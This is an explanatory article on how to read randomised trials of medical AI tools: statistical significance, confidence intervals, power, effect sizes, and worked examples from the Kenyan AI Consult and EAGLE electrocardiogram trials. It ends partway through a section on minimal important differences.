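# Statistical significance and clinical usefulness in trials of medical AI tools

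## What a trial of a medical AI tool measures

Medical AI tools are computer programs that use patterns learned from data to help diagnose, monitor or treat patients. For example, one program marks suspicious spots on a scan, and another warns hospital staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The standard way to find out whether such a tool does any good is a randomised controlled trial, in which researchers use chance to decide who gets the tool and then compare what happens in each group. They usually report whether the difference between the groups is statistically significant, which means roughly that a difference of that size would be surprising if the tool did nothing. This is separate from whether the tool is clinically useful, which means that patients, or the clinicians who look after them, end up better off by an amount worth having.

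Suppose a group of hospitals runs a randomised trial of software that moves urgent chest scans to the top of the radiologist's list. The trial covers 20,000 scans, with the software switched on for half of them. The average wait for a report is 64 minutes without the software and 61 minutes with it. With so many scans, a three-minute difference is easily statistically significant. The hospitals can truthfully announce that the tool succeeded in a large randomised trial, because the trial measured waiting time and waiting time fell. But the patients in both groups get the same diagnoses and treatment, and go home on the same day.

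Conversely, a small trial can miss statistical significance even though the tool prevents a worthwhile number of deaths. To tell such cases apart, readers need to know what the researchers measured, whom they studied, what they compared the tool with, and how long the trial lasted.

### The parts of a trial

In the simplest trial, an intervention group gets the tool and a control group gets something else, called the comparator. Chance alone decides which group each participant joins, so the groups should start out alike in age, illness and everything else, apart from random differences. Researchers can then attribute a later difference between the groups to the tool.

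How big that difference looks depends partly on the comparator, as Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guide to a checklist that many medical journals endorse for reporting trials. A chatbot for depression is likely to show a larger benefit when compared with a waiting list than with a therapist. Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues (2026) reviewed 54 randomised trials of AI tools in *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*. The control group got nothing or joined a waiting list in 12 trials, got standard care in 30, and got a human-delivered equivalent, such as therapy by telephone, in 12.

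Usual care varies between hospitals and can change during a trial, and Hopewell and colleagues note that researchers often describe it incompletely. This matters for AI trials in general practice. In *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care*, Zhong, Zhu and Huang (2025) report that 18 of the 19 published trials they found used usual care as the comparator. A clinic with better usual care than the trial sites had may gain less from the same tool.

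Researchers also have to choose what to randomise, which is often individual patients. But a doctor who sees the software's advice about one patient may then treat a control patient differently too, and some software is hard to switch on for only half a ward. In a cluster-randomised trial, researchers therefore randomise whole groups, such as clinicians, practices or hospitals. These trials need more patients, because patients of the same practice tend to resemble each other and so each extra patient adds less information.

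Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, reviewed nine studies of AI decision support, which is software that gives clinicians warnings or advice. Six were randomised trials. Three randomised patients or their visits, one randomised primary care teams, and one randomised emergency department shifts. The sixth randomised 50 physicians, who worked through standardised cases instead of seeing patients, so it could test doctors' reasoning but not directly measure effects on patients' health.

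Assigning a tool by cluster can also affect which patients enter a trial. In the trial of primary care teams, patients entered when a clinician ordered an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity), and the clinician already knew whether the team had the software. Taj and colleagues could not rule out that this knowledge affected who had the test, and so who was in each group.

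An outcome is something researchers measure in both groups. The primary outcome, which they name in advance, is the one they base the trial's main conclusion on. They normally use it to calculate how many patients they need. All other outcomes are secondary and carry less weight.

A trial's outcome must be defined precisely enough for another team to measure exactly the same thing. "Depression" is too vague, but "the proportion of patients whose score on a particular depression scale has at least halved eight weeks after randomisation" is precise enough. Researchers should fix the outcome in advance, because a team that measures twenty things and chooses its outcome afterwards will often find one that improved by luck. Hopewell and colleagues cite a comparison of 102 trials with their original protocols, in which 62% of the published reports had changed, added or dropped at least one primary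 outcome.

Follow-up is how long researchers keep measuring outcomes. In the trials that Ceccarelli and colleagues collected, it ran from two weeks to a year, with a median of about 12 weeks. Twelve weeks is long enough to see whether radiologists report scans faster or whether a depression score changes, but too short to learn whether finding cancers earlier saves lives or whether people are still using an exercise app months later.

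### From an accurate model to a better-off patient

Several steps separate a correct prediction from a healthier patient, and most of them depend on people. Coiera (2019), in *Assessing Technology Success and Failure Using Information Value Chain Theory*, describes these steps for health information systems in general. A clinician uses the system and receives information, which may change a decision. The new decision may change the patient's care, which may change the patient's health. For an AI tool, it helps to add the model's accuracy at the start and to separate the markers researchers often measure from the outcomes patients care about.

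| Link | Typical measure | How researchers can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Model accuracy | Share of diseased and healthy people the model classifies correctly | Run the model on stored cases with known diagnoses |
| Clinician decision | Diagnoses or plans with and without the tool | Trial, or a study in which clinicians read the same cases both ways |
| Care process | Time to report a scan, tests ordered, drugs prescribed | Trial |
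| Surrogate outcome | Polyps found, blood pressure | Trial |
| Patient-important outcome | Survival, symptoms, ability to function | Trial with enough patients and long enough follow-up |

Some tools skip a link. A sepsis alert, for instance, may lead to earlier antibiotics, which may improve survival with no marker in between.

A tool can perform well without helping patients, because any step between its output and the patient's health can fail. *Defining the clinical pathway in cochrane diagnostic test accuracy reviews* gives the example of a test that is 99% accurate but may do nothing for patients if no effective treatment exists. Ceccarelli and colleagues reviewed a Danish trial of software that monitored emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. The software detected more cases, but dispatchers often ignored the alerts, and their own recognition rate did not improve significantly.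 In an American trial, doctors with an AI tool needed 3.5 minutes to review an asthma patient's chart instead of 11.3, but the number of asthma attacks did not change significantly.

Coiera adds that events become rarer but usually more valuable along the chain. In an invented example, software raises 1,000 alerts. Clinicians read 800 of them and rethink their plans for 200 patients. Treatment changes for 100 of those patients, and 10 avoid a complication they would otherwise have had. The software is meant to prevent such complications, but the 10 avoided are far harder to detect in a trial than the 200 reconsidered plans.

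A trial needs just under 400 patients in each group to detect a rise in the share treated on time from 50% to 60%, but about 6,700 in each to detect a fall in deaths from 5% to 4%. Both figures come from the standard sample-size formula, with the usual significance threshold of 0.05 and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Smaller trials are cheaper and finish sooner, so it is not surprising that many teams choose a primary outcome that the tool would affect early, such as timely treatment, rather than a later one, such as death.

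A trial can reasonably measure something other than better health when the tool has a different aim. Coiera gives the example of a video consultation service meant only to spare patients the trip to the doctor. It succeeds if it does this at a reasonable cost without making their health worse, and it shouldn't be expected to lengthen their lives. The same goes for software that a hospital buys purely to save radiologists' time. Measuring only speed is a problem when someone has promised better health.

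A randomised trial can test any link from the clinician's decision onwards, provided researchers measure it in both groups. Researchers can measure accuracy without randomisation. A trial cannot easily prove that one link caused the next, because researchers randomise who gets the tool but not who acts on it. Taj and colleagues discuss a non-randomised study of a sepsis alert in which patients' risk of death was 3.3 percentage points lower, after statistical adjustment, when clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours. But clinicians may well respond faster to patients who are more clearly infected, or on shifts with more staff, and Taj and colleagues judged the study to be at serious risk of bias. Comparing patients whose doctors followed the software with patients whose doctors did not has the same problem, even within a randomised trial.

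Much of the published research doesn't reach these later links. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, looked for papers on 173 AI products approved for sale in Europe. They added 421 papers to an earlier survey, extending it to March 2023. Of these, 241 measured how accurate the software was on its own. Only 99, about 24%, went further, and that count includes papers on whether radiologists make better diagnoses with the software than without it.

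### What reviews of the trials find

Most published trials of medical AI have positive results on the outcomes they were designed to measure. Ceccarelli and colleagues classed 40 of their 54 trials (74%) as positive, nine as neutral, four as mixed and one as negative. An earlier paper by Han, Acosta and colleagues, *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (2024), reported favourable results in 70 of 86 trials (81%). Of the 86 primary outcomes, 46 concerned how well clinicians or software detected or measured disease.

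Ceccarelli and colleagues call a trial "positive" if it found a statistically significant improvement in its primary outcome. Elsewhere in their methods, they define the term more loosely and say they also weighed the size of the effect and the trial authors' interpretation. The primary outcome can be anything, so the invented trial of chest scans, with its three-minute result, would count as positive. The 74% is therefore the share of trials that met the target their designers had set, whether that was survival or the number of steps a person walks in a day.

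The label "neutral" can also make a tool seem less useful than it is. In one trial of people at risk of diabetes, 31.7% of those in an AI-based lifestyle programme reached the goal, compared with 31.9% of those with human coaches. The researchers had set out to show that the programme was no worse than human coaching, and they did, but Ceccarelli and colleagues classified the trial as neutral.

Their category of "clinical" outcomes needs similar care because it includes diagnostic accuracy and whether patients keep to their treatment, as well as symptoms and death. They conclude that significant results were more common than "formally adjudicated clinical importance", meaning a formal judgement that the improvement mattered. They add that several of the positive labels were based on intermediate steps, care processes or patients' engagement with an app rather than on health.

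The trials also vary in quality, and the most positive results come from the weakest ones. Chatbots and other programs that adapt to the patient had the best record, with 19 positive trials out of 22, but only two of the 22 were at low risk of bias and nine were at high risk. Many were small and short, and relied on patients' reports of how they felt, though the patients knew whether they had been given a chatbot.

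Heart medicine shows much the same pattern. Ong, Ang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*, found that 22 of 31 trials (71%) had a significant benefit on the primary outcome, which was mostly an intermediate measure of care. About two-thirds of the trials followed patients for less than a year. More encouragingly, when Ong and colleagues pooled trials of decision support based on medical images, patients in the AI groups had about a quarter fewer major cardiovascular events, a category that typically covers heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease. These events matter directly to patients, but the certainty of the evidence was low or very low for every pooled outcome, so the result supports running larger trials more than it supports buying the software.

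Taj and colleagues' review is the most useful of these here because it separates care processes from patients' health. Its nine studies covered 110,452 patients, plus the 50 physicians who worked on standardised cases. The software fairly consistently improved the processes it targeted. Patients with sepsis got antibiotics sooner, and doctors found more cases of weak heart function. The physicians' trial was the exception, with no significant gain in diagnostic reasoning. Taj and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence on care processes as moderate.

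Taj and colleagues rate the strength of the evidence on patients' health as low. Four of the nine studies reported fewer deaths, but three of the four were not randomised, so something other than the software may explain the difference. The fourth was a randomised trial of nearly 16,000 hospital patients in Taiwan, in which software read electrocardiograms and warned doctors about patients at high risk of dying. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the AI group had died, compared with 4.3% in the control group. The reduction was mainly among patients whose electrocardiograms the software had classed as high-risk. Taj and colleagues treat this as a reason for caution, though one would expect to see an effect in that group, since a warning about one patient is unlikely to help others.

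There is some evidence that these tools help patients, but it is thin and may overstate the benefit. Taj and colleagues did not search trial registries or preprints, and they consider it a realistic possibility that disappointing results went unpublished. None of the nine research teams named harms in advance as an outcome, so it is unclear whether the gains came with unnecessary antibiotics or follow-up tests.

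## Statistical significance and what it leaves open

Most published trials of medical AI count as positive, usually because their main result was statistically significant. By convention, researchers call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the tool had no effect and the statistical model held.

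The statistical model is the set of assumptions behind the calculation. For example, it assumes that the tool was assigned at random and that the researchers did not choose the analysis with the most favorable result. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) point out in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that a small p-value may mean only that one of these assumptions is false.

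### What a p-value does not measure

If you toss a fair coin 100 times, there is about a 3.5% chance that it will land on the same side 61 times or more. Someone who gets 61 heads therefore has a p-value of 0.035 for the hypothesis that the coin is fair. If the coin came out of somebody's pocket, it is still almost certainly fair and the 61 heads came up by chance, so the p-value does not mean there is a 3.5% chance that the coin is fair.

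A p-value does not measure the probability that a hypothesis is true, as the American Statistical Association stated in 2016 (Wasserstein and Lazar, *The ASA Statement on p-Values*). Suppose researchers test 1,000 AI tools, of which 100 work, and count any result with a p-value below 0.05 as significant. If each trial has an 80% chance of detecting a tool that works, about 80 of the working tools will get significant results. So will about 45 of the 900 useless ones, because 5% of their trials will cross the threshold by chance. About 45 of the 125 significant results, or 36%, will therefore come from tools that don't work.

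The 0.05 threshold is only a convention, and results with p-values of 0.049 and 0.051 are almost equally strong evidence. In 2019 an editorial in a journal of the American Statistical Association (ASA) recommended that researchers stop using the phrase "statistically significant". A task force convened by the association's president disagreed. In the *ASA President's Task Force Statement on Statistical Significance and Replicability*, it called significance tests important tools that researchers should not abandon, but accepted that they do not necessarily measure practical significance. The two sides disagree about whether to keep the label, but neither thinks the label shows that a result is useful.

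### How a large trial makes a trivial difference significant

A p-value depends on how big the difference is, how much the measurements vary and how many there are. In the invented trial of software that reorders chest scans, the average wait for a report fell from 64 minutes to 61. Suppose individual waits have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 60 minutes. The table shows the same three-minute reduction in trials of four sizes.

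| Scans in the trial | Saving | 95% confidence interval | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3 minutes | 13.6 minutes slower to 19.6 faster | 0.72 |
| 2,000 | 3 minutes | 2.3 minutes slower to 8.3 faster | 0.26 |
| 20,000 | 3 minutes | 1.3 to 4.7 minutes faster | 0.0004 |
| 200,000 | 3 minutes | 2.5 to 3.5 minutes faster | Below 0.0001 |

The saving is no more useful in the last row than in the first. With a million scans, even a 15-second saving would be statistically significant (p-value of about 0.04). Software trials can reach this size fairly easily because hospital computers automatically record data such as reporting times.

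### Confidence intervals and power

The third column is more informative than the fourth. A 95% confidence interval is the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data. As Greenland and colleagues explain, it contains every effect size that would give a p-value above 0.05 if researchers tested that size instead of zero. If the interval excludes zero, the result is therefore statistically significant at the 0.05 level.

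The "95%" in a 95% confidence interval describes the method used to calculate it. If researchers used this method in many trials, and its assumptions held, 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. People often mistakenly say that a particular interval has a 95% chance of containing the true effect.

Suppose a hospital would buy the scan software only if it saved at least ten minutes. The 200-scan trial barely helps it decide, since the true effect could easily be a saving of 15 minutes or a delay of ten. Based on the 20,000-scan trial, the hospital should not buy the software, even though the result is highly significant, because the whole interval lies below a saving of five minutes.

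Power is the probability that a trial will give a significant result if the tool has an effect of a stated size. Researchers often plan for 80%, accepting a one-in-five chance of missing a real effect of that size. As a result, trials look more contradictory than they are. Greenland and colleagues calculate that if a treatment works and two trials each have 80% power, there is a 32% chance that one will be significant and the other won't.

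Power is useful for planning. Once the results are in, the confidence interval is a better guide to which effects remain plausible.

### The AI Consult trial

A recent trial of AI Consult in Kenya shows how much a non-significant result can leave open. AI Consult is a decision-support tool built into the medical records of Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of the network's patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and treat patients on their own. As the officer types, GPT-4o, a large language model from OpenAI, checks the notes in the background. The tool shows a green signal if it finds no problem, yellow for a minor problem and red for a critical one. Officers can ignore the advice.

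NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinical officer who thought a four-month-old boy just had a cold, until a yellow box from the tool prompted her to check his heart. A specialist later confirmed a heart defect. A trial is needed to find out whether such cases are common enough to change overall patient outcomes.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a cluster-randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics. Of the 103 clinical officers randomised, 52 had AI Consult and 51 had the same record system with the tool switched off. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

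The primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or having a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which group a patient was in.

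Treatment failed for 102 of the 4,693 patients analysed in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of the 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08, p = 0.13). The odds ratio is the AI group's odds of failure (failures divided by non-failures) divided by the control group's, so a ratio below 1 favours the tool. Because failure was rare, 0.77 means roughly 23% fewer failures after adjustment. The result was not statistically significant because the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect.

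### Why the raw rates and the adjusted estimate disagree

The raw treatment failure rate was slightly higher in the AI group, with an unadjusted odds ratio of about 1.08, but the adjusted estimate favours the tool. The two estimates probably differ because the groups' patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. At Zimmerman, the busiest clinic, the AI group had 1,088 patients and the control group 401, while at Pipeline the AI group had 90 and the control group 585. If treatment failed more often at clinics like Zimmerman than at clinics like Pipeline, whichever officer the patient saw, the AI group's overall failure rate would be higher even if the tool had no effect.

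An invented example with two clinics shows how this works.

| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with many failures | 75 of 2,500 (3.0%) | 60 of 1,500 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with few failures | 12 of 1,500 (0.8%) | 25 of 2,500 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics together | 87 of 4,000 (2.2%) | 85 of 4,000 (2.1%) |

The AI group does better at each clinic but slightly worse overall, because more of its patients go to the clinic where failure is common. Comparing patients within each clinic removes the problem, and the adjustment does roughly this.

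This explanation is an inference from the number of patients at each clinic, and Agweyu and colleagues do not offer it. A few busy officers with unusually high or low failure rates could have produced the same reversal. The clinic-by-clinic estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is consistent with the explanation but gives it less support than the count suggests, because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

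The adjusted estimate is still the better guide, but a result that changes direction after adjustment depends heavily on the statistical model and deserves less confidence than one where the raw and adjusted figures agree. NPR reported the adjusted figure as "a 23% decrease in treatment failures", which gives the impression that the AI group had fewer failures, although it had eight more.

### How many patients the trial needed

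Agweyu and colleagues planned for 80% power to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. It would be impressive if a tool that only gives advice could halve treatment failure, and a smaller benefit could still be worth having. To see what it would take to detect one, start with the standard formula for the number of patients in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

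Here p₁ is the failure rate expected without the tool, and p₂ is the rate expected with it. The 1.96 comes from the 0.05 threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

The formula assumes that every patient provides independent information. To allow for the resemblance between patients in the same cluster, researchers multiply the total by a design effect. For clusters of equal size, this is 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of patients per cluster and ρ is the intracluster correlation. The correlation is 0 if an officer's patients are no more alike than any others and 1 if they all have the same outcome. The Kenyan team expected about 90 patients per officer and a design effect of 1.5, so the trial needs 50% more patients even though the implied correlation is only about 0.006.

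The team also expected to lose track of 10% of patients, so the last step is to divide by 0.9.

| Step | Fall from 2% to 1% | Fall from 2% to 1.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in each group | 2,300 | 17,300 |
| Both groups | 4,600 | 34,600 |
| Multiplied by the design effect of 1.5 | 6,900 | 52,000 |
| Divided by 0.9 for lost patients | 7,700 | 57,700 |

The team's target of 9,000 patients was therefore ample for detecting a halving of the failure rate. Detecting a fall to 1.6%, which means preventing one failure in five, would take roughly 58,000 patients. The trial analysed 9,347, which gave it only about a 22% chance of detecting a fall of that size.

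The precision was limited mainly because Agweyu and colleagues planned for such a large effect. They put it partly down to a lower failure rate than they had expected, but the control group's rate was 2.0%, exactly what they had planned for.

Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. On the assumptions in the table, a trial of that size could detect a fall from 2% to about 1.74%.

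### What the result rules out

Some coverage turned "not significant" into "no effect". The medical reference service epocrates reported that patient outcomes "didn't budge", and Pkhakadze (2026), in *Key Finding*, wrote in a headline that the tool "Shows No Benefit". Agweyu and colleagues make the same slip in their abstract, where they write that the tool "did not reduce treatment failure" before adding that any benefit is probably modest.

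The p-value of 0.13 means that if the tool had no effect and the statistical model's assumptions held, about 13% of such trials would show a difference at least this large in either direction. The data are compatible with no effect, and about equally compatible with an odds ratio of 0.59, which would mean about 40% fewer failures. A reduction of about 23% fits the data better than either.

Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool prevented five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a 95% credible interval from 13 fewer failures to 1 more. A credible interval comes from a Bayesian analysis. Unlike a confidence interval, it can be read as having a 95% probability of containing the true value, if one accepts the model and its starting assumptions about likely effects.

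If the model is right, the tool is unlikely to prevent more than 13 treatment failures per 1,000 patients or to cause more than one. A clinic could then be fairly confident that the tool would not greatly increase failures, but could not expect it to prevent most of them.

The trial's results also make a halving of failures unlikely, but they don't rule it out. A halving corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.5, which is just outside the confidence interval, and to an absolute reduction of 10 failures per 1,000, which is inside the credible interval. The two intervals come from different statistical models, so one can include a value near its limit that the other excludes.

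A small benefit might well be worth paying for, because running the language model cost about four US cents per patient. If it did prevent five failures per 1,000 patients, each prevented failure would cost about $8, not counting the cost of building and supporting the system.

The same caution applies to harm. Fourteen patients in the AI group went to hospital or died, compared with 17 in the control group. The adjusted odds ratio was again 0.77, but with an interval of 0.30 to 1.94, so the data are compatible with a large reduction in these events and also with almost twice as many. An independent review attributed none of these events to the tool, which is somewhat reassuring. Still, the abstract's statement that the tool "was safe" is too strong, and Agweyu and colleagues warn against treating the lack of a difference as evidence of equal safety.

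### Testing many outcomes at once

The trial did find significant differences in some secondary outcomes. The panel of family physicians reviewed records from 2,000 visits without knowing which officers had used the tool. The physicians rated the AI group's work higher for diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74), completeness of notes (1.68) and treatment plan (1.71), with p-values below 0.001 for all three.

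The more tests researchers run, the more likely they are to get a small p-value by chance. If a tool has no effect on any of 20 unrelated outcomes, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be significant at the 0.05 level. This problem, called multiple testing, is worst when readers see only the significant results. One of Wasserstein and Lazar's principles is that researchers should disclose how many hypotheses they explored and every p-value they computed.

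The simplest way to adjust for multiple comparisons is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Agweyu and colleagues report at least 13 secondary comparisons between the groups without adjusting for multiple testing. Dividing 0.05 by 13 gives a threshold of about 0.004, and the p-values for the three ratings of officers' work are well below it.

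Officers with the tool classed 50% of eligible patients as at risk of type 2 diabetes, compared with 54% in the control group (p = 0.023). Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool had already identified some of these patients as having diabetes. That may be right, but chance could also explain the difference.

Consultation length is a real example of the problem illustrated by the invented chest scans. The median was 11 minutes in both groups, yet the p-value was 0.031. The statistical test compared all the consultation times, not just the medians, and with thousands of patients it could detect a very small shift. Even if the shift is real, it probably wouldn't matter to a patient or a clinic manager.

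Spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient in the AI group after adjustment, with an interval of 4 to 25 cents, against an average of $3.85 in the control group. That saving is more than the four cents it cost to run the model. The result needs caution because the team had not planned this analysis and looked at several categories of medicine. Officers with the tool prescribed antibiotics to patients with fever about as often as the others did, and the team suggests that they may have chosen cheaper ones. The saving is worth testing as a planned outcome in the next trial.

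### The earlier study of almost the same tool

A year before the trial results appeared, a larger study at Penda had seemed much more encouraging. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult at 15 clinics. Penda had randomly assigned the tool to half of the clinicians in each clinic. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%).

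These figures come from physicians' ratings of visits in a random sample of 5,666, not from all 40,000 visits. Because the team tested four kinds of error, it adjusted the results with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results and is less strict than Bonferroni. All four results stayed significant. The weakest, a 10% fall in errors in choosing which tests to order, had a p-value of 0.034 and would not have met the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0125.

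The two studies of AI Consult look much more alike side by side than they do at first sight, when one seems to have found that the tool works and the other that it doesn't.

| | Korom and colleagues | Agweyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' ratings | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors | Higher ratings for diagnoses and treatment plans |
| Patients' results | 3.8% not feeling better with the tool, 4.3% without | 2.2% treatment failure with the tool, 2.0% without; adjusted odds ratio 0.77 |
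| P-value for patients' results | 0.23 | 0.13 |

Both studies found that decisions were rated higher, but neither could establish whether patients had better outcomes. The earlier figures on how patients felt are also weak evidence, because only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call.

Errors were far easier to study than treatment failures because they were so common. Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool prevented a diagnostic error in one visit out of 18. Together with the 16% relative reduction, this implies that raters found diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it. Without allowing for clustering, a study needs about 1,100 visits in each group to detect that difference, compared with 17,300 to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1.6%.

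Fewer errors may also make little difference to how patients feel two weeks later. Alastair Denniston, another of the trial's authors, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many patients in primary care have conditions that clear up without much treatment. A patient with a cold who gets the wrong diagnosis will usually recover anyway. Other errors, such as missing high blood pressure, may cause harm years after a 14-day trial has ended.

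How clinicians used the tool may also matter. Korom and colleagues found that clinicians at first often left red alerts unresolved, and treatment errors fell by only about 4%. Penda then coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with their colleagues, and the 13% reduction was measured in the period that followed. The later trial added no incentives to use the tool. Its panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but officers had fully followed the advice in only 195 cases and partly followed it in another 573.

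The tool may have improved the notes more than the care. The raters in both studies worked from written records, and a fuller note can make the same decision look better justified. AI Consult prompts clinicians to fill gaps in those records. By the end of the earlier study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without.

The raters in the earlier study also agreed only modestly about what was an error. But because they did not know which clinicians had the tool, their disagreements would be more likely to make a real difference harder to detect than to create a false one. OpenAI funded that study, chose the raters and helped with the analysis. The similar ratings in the later trial are therefore valuable, because the Gates Foundation funded it and OpenAI had no role in running it. However, two of the trial's authors, including Korom, hold stock options in Penda.

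## Effect size and the smallest difference that matters

If a hospital wants scan software to save at least ten minutes, it can check whether the confidence interval reaches ten minutes. Few buyers have such a figure in mind, so when they read that a tool raised diagnoses by a third or lowered burnout by 0.44 points, they first have to work out how large that effect is and whether it matters.

### Four ways to express an effect

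The effect size is how much the outcomes of the trial groups differ. Researchers can express it in several ways, and their choice can make the same result look impressive or negligible.

The EAGLE trial, which Yao and colleagues reported in *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021), tested software that reads electrocardiograms to identify patients whose hearts may be pumping weakly. Doctors measure pumping strength by the ejection fraction, the share of blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat, and the trial counted 50% or less as low. The condition is treatable, but doctors often miss it. They usually confirm it with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart.

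The trial randomised 120 primary care teams and included 22,641 adults with no history of heart failure who were having an electrocardiogram anyway. Within 90 days, doctors who saw the software's results had newly diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 2.1% of their patients, compared with 1.6% in the control group. Among the 6% of patients whom the software flagged as likely to have the condition, the diagnosis rates were 19.5% and 14.5%.

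In the formulas below, p₁ is the rate without the tool and p₂ is the rate with it.

| Measure | Formula | All patients | Flagged patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative risk | p₂ ÷ p₁ | 1.31 | 1.34 |
| Odds ratio | [p₂ ÷ (1 − p₂)] ÷ [p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)] | 1.32 | 1.43 |
| Absolute risk difference | p₂ − p₁ | 0.5 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Number needed to treat | 1 ÷ (p₂ − p₁), ignoring any minus sign | 200 | 20 |

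The relative risk is almost the same in both columns, with about a third more diagnoses in each, but the absolute risk difference is ten times as large among flagged patients. A relative measure doesn't account for how common the outcome was to begin with, so it can't show how many people a tool affects. A tool that cuts deaths by 30% saves three people per 1,000 if 1% would otherwise die, and 60 per 1,000 if 20% would.

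The odds ratio is close to the relative risk when the outcome is rare, so it was safe to read the Kenyan trial's odds ratio of 0.77 as roughly 23% fewer treatment failures. When the outcome is common, the odds ratio is further from 1 than the relative risk. If a tool cuts the share of exhausted doctors from 60% to 40%, the relative risk is 0.67, a fall of a third. The odds ratio is 0.44, and a reader who mistakes it for a relative risk will think exhaustion fell by more than half. Researchers report odds ratios because the usual statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes produces them.

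### How many patients for one extra diagnosis

The number needed to treat is how many people must get the tool for one more of them to have a desired outcome or avoid a bad one. In EAGLE, it is a number needed to test. The software read about 200 patients' electrocardiograms for each extra diagnosis. Among the patients it flagged, the number was about 20.

The figures of 200 electrocardiograms and 20 flagged patients per extra diagnosis are not quite consistent. The software flags about one patient in 17, so if it helped only through its flags, each extra diagnosis would take about 330 electrocardiograms. The figure is 200 because the AI group also had more diagnoses among patients the software had not flagged. That could be chance, or being in the trial may have made doctors more alert to weak hearts in general. A clinic that expects only the flags to help can expect to need closer to 330.

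A number needed to treat also looks more exact than it is. Among flagged patients, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio was 1.08 to 1.91. With a control rate of 14.5%, that converts to between about 10 and 100 flagged patients per extra diagnosis. For all patients, the published interval of 1.01 to 1.61 converts to between about 105 and 6,300 patients. The lower limit of 1.01 may be a misprint, because it does not fit the published p-value of 0.007. A limit of about 1.08 would fit, and would reduce the 6,300 to about 800.

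The extra diagnoses required relatively little extra scanning. Among flagged patients, 49.6% in the AI group and 38.1% in the control group had an echocardiogram, or a little over two additional scans for each additional diagnosis. *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* reports that doctors found an ejection fraction of 40% or less, a more serious weakness, in 0.9% of the AI group and 0.6% of the control group. That is one extra case for every 300 to 430 patients, depending on how the percentages were rounded.

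EAGLE is now an old trial, and the wider evidence is less clear. Ong and colleagues pooled trials of AI-read electrocardiograms and found a relative risk of 1.22 for detecting heart failure, with an interval from 0.70 to 2.14. Results varied between trials far more than chance would explain.

### Differences on a scale

Diagnoses are yes-or-no outcomes. For minutes or pain scores, researchers can subtract one group's average from the other's. To compare results from different scales, they often go on to calculate the standardised mean difference, also known as Cohen's d:

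d = (average with the tool − average without it) ÷ standard deviation

In the invented trial of chest scans, the software saved three minutes and waits had a standard deviation of 60 minutes, so d is 0.05. The psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested calling 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, as a rough guide for researchers who had no better basis for judging. These labels don't measure importance, though many papers now use them as if they did. If waits at another hospital had a standard deviation of only three minutes, the same three-minute saving would have a d of 1, which is "large", but patients there would be no better off than those in the first trial.

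A standardised difference is mainly useful for combining studies. The original units, such as minutes or points on a scale, are usually better for judging whether an effect is worth having.

### What patients would notice

The minimal important difference is the smallest change in an outcome that patients would notice and value. Researchers estimate it in two main ways.

In the anchor method, patients fill in a questionnaire, say about pain, and fill it in again some weeks later. The second time, they also answer a plain question, called the anchor, about whether their pain has changed. Suppose the results are as follows.

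| Answer to the plain question | Average change in pain score |
|---|---|
| Much better | 22 points better |
| A little better | 9 points better |
| About the same | 2 points better |
| Worse | 7 points worse |

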